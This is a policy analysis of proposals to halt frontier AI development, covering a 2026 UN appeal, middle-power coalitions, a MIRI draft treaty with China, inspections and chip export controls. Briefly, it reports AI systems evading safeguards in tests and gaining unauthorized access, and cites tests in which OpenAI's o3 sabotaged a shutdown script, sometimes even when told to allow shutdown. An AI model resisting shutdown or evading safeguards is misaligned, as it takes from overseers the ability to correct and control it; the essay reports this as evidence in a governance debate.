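On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal during the UN General Assembly. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, warns that AI systems have recently evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

Its first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

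The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other and give every region access to scientific expertise. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

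None of this would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, names no thresholds and does not create the institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the appeal does not openly suggest a slowdown. Testing before release also comes late for the danger a halt is meant to prevent, because developers have already built the system by then and may be using it themselves. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would act before training began. The signatories would respond to a crossed red line by holding a meeting, while Conjecture and ControlAI would punish the country that crossed it.

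The group would not yet satisfy the 20% conditions either. On the same IMF and UN figures, the first 20 countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population. Counting the whole European Union raises these shares to about 25% and 9%, but the Commission cannot commit France, which did not sign at the launch. Britain did not sign either. The Tribune lists India, Japan and South Korea among the others that did not sign, and in its view India wanted to keep its options open. India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and has stayed out of WAICO, China's international AI organization.

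The appeal still shows that leaders from several continents are willing to ask publicly for control over technology that other countries are building. Supporters of a halt can build on its mention of verification. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls made during the UN meetings but wanted practical solutions to follow.

In November, France brought together a different group of governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the companies promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Britain and Japan took part this time, but Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

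### Would middle powers go through with it?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that middle powers could make the United States do anything about AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that Washington regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity, and that American politicians could easily win votes by defying foreign demands. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what their aim requires, including threats by middle powers to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He agrees with them about the scale of pressure needed but cannot see it working.

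The United States could also act before the whole coalition does, approaching members one at a time to threaten some and offer others an exemption. When a critic raised this, one of the plan's authors admitted that the first version did not solve the problem and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. The author put more trust in conviction, arguing that bribes would have little effect on leaders who believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end their country's independence. That may be right, but the coalition would then need governments that believe in the danger much more strongly than their signatures on a non-binding appeal imply. The United Arab Emirates relies on American chips and could sign that appeal at little risk, but joining an embargo on American AI would be riskier.

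Existing laws give little sign that middle powers are ready to embargo a superpower over its AI research. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 middle-power jurisdictions, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which ranged from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

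An AI disaster might change reluctant governments' minds. Schwab and colleagues summarize work by Chatham House researchers, who expect meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders. This is a problem for the plan's timing, because its economic measures work best early, while a crisis becomes more likely as AI grows more powerful. Supporters would have to hope for a disaster frightening enough to make governments act, but early enough that sanctions could still stop a superpower.

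According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate instead on how people and companies use AI within their borders. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he also proposes that they build frontier models together, so that they do not depend on countries that could cut them off. A joint laboratory might protect their economies, but it would make a halt harder to reach, because it would add another developer that had to stop and whose promise the others had to trust.

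Middle powers that want a halt could also take a less confrontational role. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that they should build international safety frameworks in close cooperation with Silicon Valley, because the superpowers have chosen to compete. Schwab and colleagues think individual middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier companies, but can build the practical machinery such treaties need. These countries could give their evaluation bodies legal powers, agree on what counts as a serious incident and train inspectors before any superpower agrees to a halt. These steps would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing, but would leave less work to do if either government changed its mind.

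## The case against halting without China

An allied coalition and a middle-power coalition would both start without China. Two camps think this is a mistake. MIRI supports a halt but wants China to be one of its founders. The Trump administration and some defence analysts do not want the United States to slow down at all, partly because they expect China to keep developing AI.

### Why MIRI wants China among the founders

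MIRI's argument rests on how long a halt by different founding countries could delay AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restricting anyone else, they estimated, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These rough figures from 2025 measure the time until someone else reaches today's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. Still, they suggest that China's participation would make the delay about four times as long. No other country could add as much, because none has developers so close behind. An allied coalition could extend the six months by withholding chips, though by how much is uncertain.

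China's membership would also help bring in the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, some of them reluctantly. A country that refused to join an allied coalition could still turn to China, but if China were a founder, that country would have no comparable power to turn to.

The draft agreement puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, but it could later admit other powerful states or states with particular leverage over AI. The draft keeps membership small because rules about AI will need to change often, and each additional government whose consent is needed makes them harder to change. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but the two countries could also make their own checks, so neither would have to rely on the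 word of the other or of an international inspector.

A crisis between the United States and China, over Taiwan for example, could paralyse a council of two that runs the halt. Other countries may also object to two superpowers being in charge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

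### Old enemies on the same side

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) addresses whether two rivals could run such a costly halt together by comparing it to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta competed to dominate Greece but fought Persia together. Britain and France, enemies in the Napoleonic Wars, fought together in the Crimean War 39 years later. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

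MIRI finds this comparison more useful in some ways than nuclear non-proliferation, which mainly tries to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. A halt would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence at all. MIRI also doubts that threats would deter every government or company that hopes to win the race, so the coalition would have to make superintelligence impossible to build. That would be expensive, but MIRI expects a halt to cost much less than the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP.

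The comparison with the Greek alliance against Persia is weakest in its treatment of the enemy. MIRI concedes that critics could call the threat of superintelligence unclear or deny that it comes from outside, and hopes the danger will become clearer. But a government might well hope to own a superintelligence, while Athens could not hope to own the Persian army. Members of the coalition would therefore have to give up something each was tempted to build.

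These wars also don't show that rivals have to join at the beginning. Britain had been fighting Germany for almost two years before the Soviet Union became its ally. A supporter of an allied-first halt could cite this as a precedent for starting with whoever is willing and adding a rival once it feels threatened too. But Britain was resisting Germany in the meantime, while founding members that halt their own AI development do not, by that act alone, slow a developer in China.

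Wartime coalitions also tend to end when the threat does, or sooner. The league of Spain and Venice against the Ottoman Empire lasted only two years. A halt might have to last for decades, so MIRI wants the coalition's members to prepare early for what comes afterwards, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods during the Second World War.

### A deal that leaves China in second place

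If the founders halted without China, they would still have to persuade it to join later. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that makes it permanently second. They think the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" (holding China back) to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

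Goldstein and Salib discuss slower development, but a halt would offer China different terms. If the United States and China both stopped today, China would remain several months behind, but the American lead would stop growing. That should be easier for Beijing to accept than the slowdown Amodei proposes, in which democracies try to keep their lead as large as possible.

If the allies halted alone, China could put off joining, keep developing AI and overtake them before negotiating. To make waiting less attractive, the allies would need a threat that Beijing believed.

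The 2025 trade war gives Beijing some reason to doubt such a threat. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Chinese retaliation was effective and Trump backed down. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and shown it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. A threat to throttle China would therefore work only if the founders were prepared to endure retaliation, and it could provoke China into working faster.

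### The fear that China would cheat

Opponents of a halt doubt that China would keep its promises even if it joined. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that treaties generally have legal force in the United States and allied countries, so companies there would mostly obey the limits, while in China the Communist Party would decide whether anyone had to obey them. Beijing could sign, cheat and benefit from everyone else's restraint. It also has more to gain from slowing others down, because it is behind in both AI models and hardware.

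Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with arms control. They add that a country that honors a treaty by stopping work on a technology can end up knowing less about it than a rival that continues in secret.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI almost impossible to inspect. One model might do legal work, compose phishing emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see nothing change. People already get around existing chip controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over a scheme that allegedly disguised the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny China as much AI technology as it can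 and develop its own "as quickly as possible". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the inspection argument, and that they then edited it.

More moderate analysts share some of this distrust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety, but still supports discussing AI with China.

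The US government has shown little interest in slowing down. In September 2026, Trump named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail on advanced AI, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). In November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times).

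A larger lead might not change this attitude. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the worry is partly psychological. When tests show China behind, people point to its other advantages, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. But China lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into comparable computing power. If Qian is right, an allied coalition could keep extending its lead without ever feeling safe enough to halt.

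Distrust of China is an even stronger objection to halting without China than to halting with it. If China stayed outside the coalition, it would have promised nothing, so it could keep developing AI without cheating, and it could keep inspectors out. Anyone who accepts Dodge and Hochberg's view of Beijing should therefore like an allied-first halt even less than MIRI's joint one.

Their alternative, however, assumes that the United States can control what it builds. Beating China would not protect anyone if the United States then lost control of a superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even after testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as evidence that controlling the spread of advanced AI matters, but still recommend speed.

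### Whether inspections could catch a cheat

MIRI replies that inspectors can look for the thousands of specialized chips that frontier training takes, so they do not have to work out what every model is doing. Members' agencies would trace chips through the supply chain and monitor power consumption, and inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own strategy depends on similar facts about chips, because the United States can deny them to China only while few companies can make them.

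Smuggled chips would still be a problem, and research on better algorithms would be harder to detect than a large data centre. MIRI's proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover forbidden research. These methods would probably work less well in an authoritarian country, where speaking to foreign inspectors could be dangerous.

Imperfect inspections can still be useful, as extending the earlier example shows. A government values being the only builder of superintelligence at 4 and a full halt at 2.5. It has a 50% chance of winning a race and staying in control, so racing is worth 2. If the government halts and its rival cheats undetected, the government gets nothing. If inspectors catch the rival early enough, the race resumes at the same odds and is again worth 2.

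| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time | Value of halting if the rival is 25% likely to cheat | If 50% likely | If certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.13 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 2.15 | 1.80 |

Halting is the better choice when its value exceeds 2. If the rival is certain to cheat, a halt is not worthwhile even if inspectors catch 90% of violations, and Dodge and Hochberg are right. If the rival is equally likely to comply or cheat, halting is as good as not halting when inspectors catch 75% of violations.

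Inspections can also make cheating less likely. Suppose a government that cheats unnoticed has an 80% chance of controlling what it builds. Cheating unnoticed is then worth 3.2 to it on average, compared with 2.5 for complying. If inspectors catch it and the race resumes, it gets 2. Once the chance of getting caught passes about 58%, the government does better by complying, even without further penalty.

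The halt depends on inspectors finding any secret project before it succeeds, and the less time a project needs, the earlier they must find it. Members must also act on what they learn. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was breaking it but lacked the political will to respond.

The allies could still prepare first by declaring their large chip clusters, testing inspections on each other and agreeing on limits that would take effect only when China accepted them too. This would avoid giving China a head start, but it would not slow anyone down until then.

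### Why a truce might suit both countries

China might also comply because it fears a race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should probably run. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, because neither can be confident of winning and losing would be terrible. Similarly, the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more each gains from a truce.

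Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI may be unlike a footrace. If AI speeds up economic growth or its own development, each step ahead could be worth more than the last, which gives the leader more reason to continue. In 2025 they proposed that the two countries run a joint laboratory at the frontier, rather than halt, so that both would get powerful AI at the same time. They cited New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, as evidence that rivals can make such arrangements, but those inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

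Their reasoning poses a problem for the allied strategy. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington more influence over Beijing, but that lead would also make Washington less interested in a truce. With the values used above, a government that puts its chance of winning and staying in control above 62.5% would reject a halt even if it were certain its rival would comply.

Fear of attacks using existing AI models may bring the US and Chinese governments closer. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that American officials suspect entities in China could use US models to attack critical infrastructure, and that Chinese leaders fear similar attacks on their own networks. MacCarthy thinks both should welcome talks as a way out. A halt could also appeal to governments that worry more about such attacks, or about losing the race, than about AI escaping human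 control.

History may make Beijing wary, though. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how the superpowers built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their May summit in Beijing they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. In September, shortly before the leaders met in Washington, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York. The two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other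 of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

The Washington summit on 25 September produced a plan for further talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Xi publicly called for AI to remain under human control. But Mills reports that the two sides reached no binding agreement, and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were no specific new developments on AI.

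By November the agenda had grown. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent and He planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for AI emergencies. In the same week, the United States further restricted Chinese access to American chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

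After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry mentioned no concrete limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If China accepts Bessent's version, the new understanding extends that principle to other major military operations. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

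Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new step for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

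None of these announcements limits the training of AI models or lets inspectors into a data centre. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss slower development at the September talks, but neither summit produced a commitment to it. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. Founders who waited for China would be waiting for a negotiation that neither government has publicly agreed to begin. A coalition of allies could start without China's consent, but it would need the United States', and Trump's promise of guardrails falls well short of an offer to halt.

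## Withholding chips and chipmaking equipment

A coalition that starts without some countries needs a way to slow them down and give them a reason to join. The allies could use their hold on the chip supply to do both, either by refusing to supply outsiders or by supplying only those that accept the coalition's terms.

Withholding chips does much to prevent the largest training runs but little to prevent runs near the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It also becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve.

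### The links in the chain

TSMC prints Nvidia's designs onto silicon with ASML's machines. TSMC or a packaging company then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

| Link | Main companies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Designs the vast majority of AI chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Makes about 90% of the most advanced processors |
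| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Leading suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Dominate the market |
| Servicing | The companies that built the machines | Supply parts, software and engineers |

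The 90% figure comes from Scher and colleagues. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars, is lower but rising. It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4%.

Inspectors would have few factories to watch. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips, because they have far more high-bandwidth memory and circuits specialized for multiplying matrices. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factories this closely by letting American and Soviet inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile plants.

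The most important link in the chip supply chain is in Taiwan, which is awkward because many governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state that could sign a treaty. The MIRI draft would copy an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

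Withholding AI chips takes effect sooner than withholding the machines that make them. A country that can no longer buy AI chips stops adding to its stock at once, though the chips it has will work for a few years. A country that can't buy chipmaking machines loses little at first and much more later, because a factory can produce chips for many years. The MIRI draft is therefore stricter about machines. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but a sale of machines would need the consent of every government on the Executive Council, even if both countries were members. This rule is meant to prevent a country from joining, building a chip industry with the coalition's help and then leaving.

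Withholding servicing can reduce the chipmaking capacity an outsider already has. Advanced chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular maintenance from their makers' engineers, and a factory that loses both will gradually produce less. The American rules of October 2022 applied this pressure by requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. A coalition would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to place similar limits on their companies.

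### Supply on conditions

A total embargo gives outsiders little reason to cooperate unless joining would end it, so the founders could promise chips to any country that accepts inspections and limits on training. The MIRI draft contains detailed terms for this, and an allied coalition could adopt most of them with its own officials in place of the American and Chinese ones.

Under the draft, buyers would need permission, which members would normally get and non-members normally would not. Officials would track each chip from the factory until its owner installed it.

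A buyer with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to install them at a declared site. The member's government would keep a register of each site's location and its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

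Inspectors would then check how the owner used the chips. They could install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a site with slow connections could serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to turn the chips off.

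The draft would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Without a cap, a member could stockpile chips while obeying every rule, then leave and use them for a forbidden training run. A country could also stockpile its yearly share. If it received 10,000 H100s a year, after three years it would have enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP lasting about 100 days.

Cutting off a country that breaks the rules is the hardest part. The coalition could stop new deliveries immediately, but the country would still have its existing chips. Scher and colleagues want chips that the coalition could disable remotely. They cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. Until then, the coalition would have to wait for the chips to wear out unless it was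 willing to seize or destroy them.

Under the draft, the only legal way for non-members to get computing power is to rent chips at members' monitored sites. Renting softens the penalty for staying out, since a country could serve its hospitals and businesses without signing. But it is safer than selling chips, because the chips would remain where inspectors can watch them and members can turn them off. The drafters suggest that members could ban these rentals too if they needed more pressure.

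### How many chips a training run takes

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the MIRI draft uses as its standard. Developers never get this full speed because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, one H100 performs about 3.4×10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

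| Size of the training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $90,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $9 billion |

These numbers depend on assumptions about chip speed. MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week assumes that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and use lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles that peak. Under the same assumptions, a 100-day training run would need about 12,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 120 to reach 10^24.

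Either way, the large run takes 100 times as many chips as the small one. An outsider that wanted 29,000 H100s would have to buy close to a billion dollars of hardware from a handful of suppliers, then find a building and a power supply. If members refused to sell, it could hardly get that many chips through small purchases. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their size and electricity use.

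An outsider would need $9 million and a large room for 290 chips. It might already own the chips or be able to buy them second-hand. The drafters are unsure whether governments could find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that only about 29 chips could reach in 100 days.

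So an embargo can enforce a limit at 10^26 much better than one at 10^24. At the lower limit, the coalition would have to rely on intelligence and on inspections, which non-members have not accepted. A halt modelled on the MIRI draft would have this problem, because the draft sets its limit at 10^24.

The embargo could still hurt such a country economically. Serving existing models to millions of people takes many more chips than one small training run, and a halt leaves that use legal. A government with no interest in superintelligence might therefore join so that its companies could keep buying hardware. One determined to build superintelligence would also care about losing access to hardware, but it could give its few chips to researchers and let other users go without.

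Withholding chips also does not stop outsiders from obtaining a model that someone has already trained. They can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) or steal a private one, without paying for the training run.

### How the protection wears off

The table's figures hold only if training methods stay the same. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, work that first needs 29,000 chips would need about 9,700 after one year and 3,200 after two.

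| Years from now | H100s needed if compute needs fall threefold a year | If they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 810 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

A hundredfold saving in chips takes about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year (log 100 / log 3) and 2.6 years if it improves sixfold (log 100 / log 6). An outsider could then use 290 chips to match a model that takes 29,000 today. After about 6.8 years at the slower rate, or 4.2 at the faster one, it would need only 16, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside declared sites.

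The threefold rate is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A sixfold rate is therefore slightly above that range, and at the slow end a hundredfold saving would take almost eight years.

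Those data end before developers began training models to reason at length, and AI now does some of the research itself, so the current rate may be higher. The rate is also an average, and progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues note that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If an embargo looked safe for four years, one paper describing a similar advance could cut that to two.

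Two things could slow the decay. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a country short of chips may also find fewer improvements. And if members stopped their own research, outsiders would have less to copy. How much either would help is uncertain, and neither would matter much if an outsider had already made its own discovery.

The calculation estimates how soon an outsider could reproduce a model that 10^26 FLOP can train now, not when anyone could build superintelligence, which may need much more compute or a different method altogether. If it needs much more compute, the embargo will hold for longer than estimated in the table.

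### Four years of American rules

The United States has already tried withholding chips from China, though to protect its lead rather than to halt AI. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make such chips.

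The government then extended the controls to more of the supply chain and more countries. Rules issued in October 2023 covered shipments to third countries for companies headquartered in China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that rules issued in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make outside the United States. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips, to keep restricted companies from having their own designs made there.

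In the same month, the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. A small group of American partners could buy almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, received national quotas. A company from one of these countries could get more than six times its country's ordinary quota if it earned an American certificate, which required strict compliance checks and a new review of its business with embargoed countries.

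This was conditional supply on a large scale, and a coalition could reuse its structure. A country's tier would depend on whether it had joined the coalition, and the certificate would depend on declared sites and limits on training. But the rule was never tested. Chip companies and some of America's partners protested, and in May 2025, before buyers had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

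Trump then eased part of the embargo on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip with the processing speed of an H100 and more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that took effect in January. Nvidia could ship to China no more than half of what it had sold to American customers for domestic use, buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The US government also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

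None of these conditions let Americans see what Chinese companies did with the chips. That may be tolerable for a policy meant to keep China slightly behind, since the H200 is two generations older than Nvidia's best product. But for a halt, total unmonitored computing power matters more than the age of the chips, because 29,000 old chips can do the same training run as a smaller number of new ones.

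China's government turned out to be a bigger obstacle to the sales than America's. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August but held back large imports because it wanted companies to rely less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended in October, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

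The promise of chips may not be enough to bring China into a coalition. Chinese companies want the hardware, but their government has been willing to leave it in a warehouse. Beijing may value chips more if the alternative is a complete embargo, or it may see relying on coalition members for them as a weakness to avoid. Conditional supply should work better on countries with no chip industry of their own, because they have to get their chips from others.

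American export policy has also been unsteady. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Within four years, the United States banned sales of chips of this class to China, its main rival, planned to ration them worldwide, dropped that plan, and began licensing sales to China. A country deciding whether to accept inspections in return for chips would want to know that both the offer and the threat to withhold chips would outlast the next change of policy.

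### The rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the government tightened its rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

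The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting significant computing power to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence, and operators that started before the rule have 90 days to get one. Shops and social media companies can still rent chips for systems that recommend products or posts. Unless the buyer is an American company, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The government thinks these countries are more likely than most to let chips reach China.

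Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the American export system. A coalition could threaten countries that host data centres with similar penalties, so that it would not have to catch every company that broke the rules.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At the rate used above, 758 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but 39 days for one of 10^24. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to frontier training, but a company could stay below the limit and still break the MIRI draft's ceiling. To enforce that ceiling,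 a coalition would have to monitor much smaller rentals.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. It now argues that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. A coalition's founders could avoid this problem by passing laws that explicitly cover remote access.

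According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models. A halt would need such controls.

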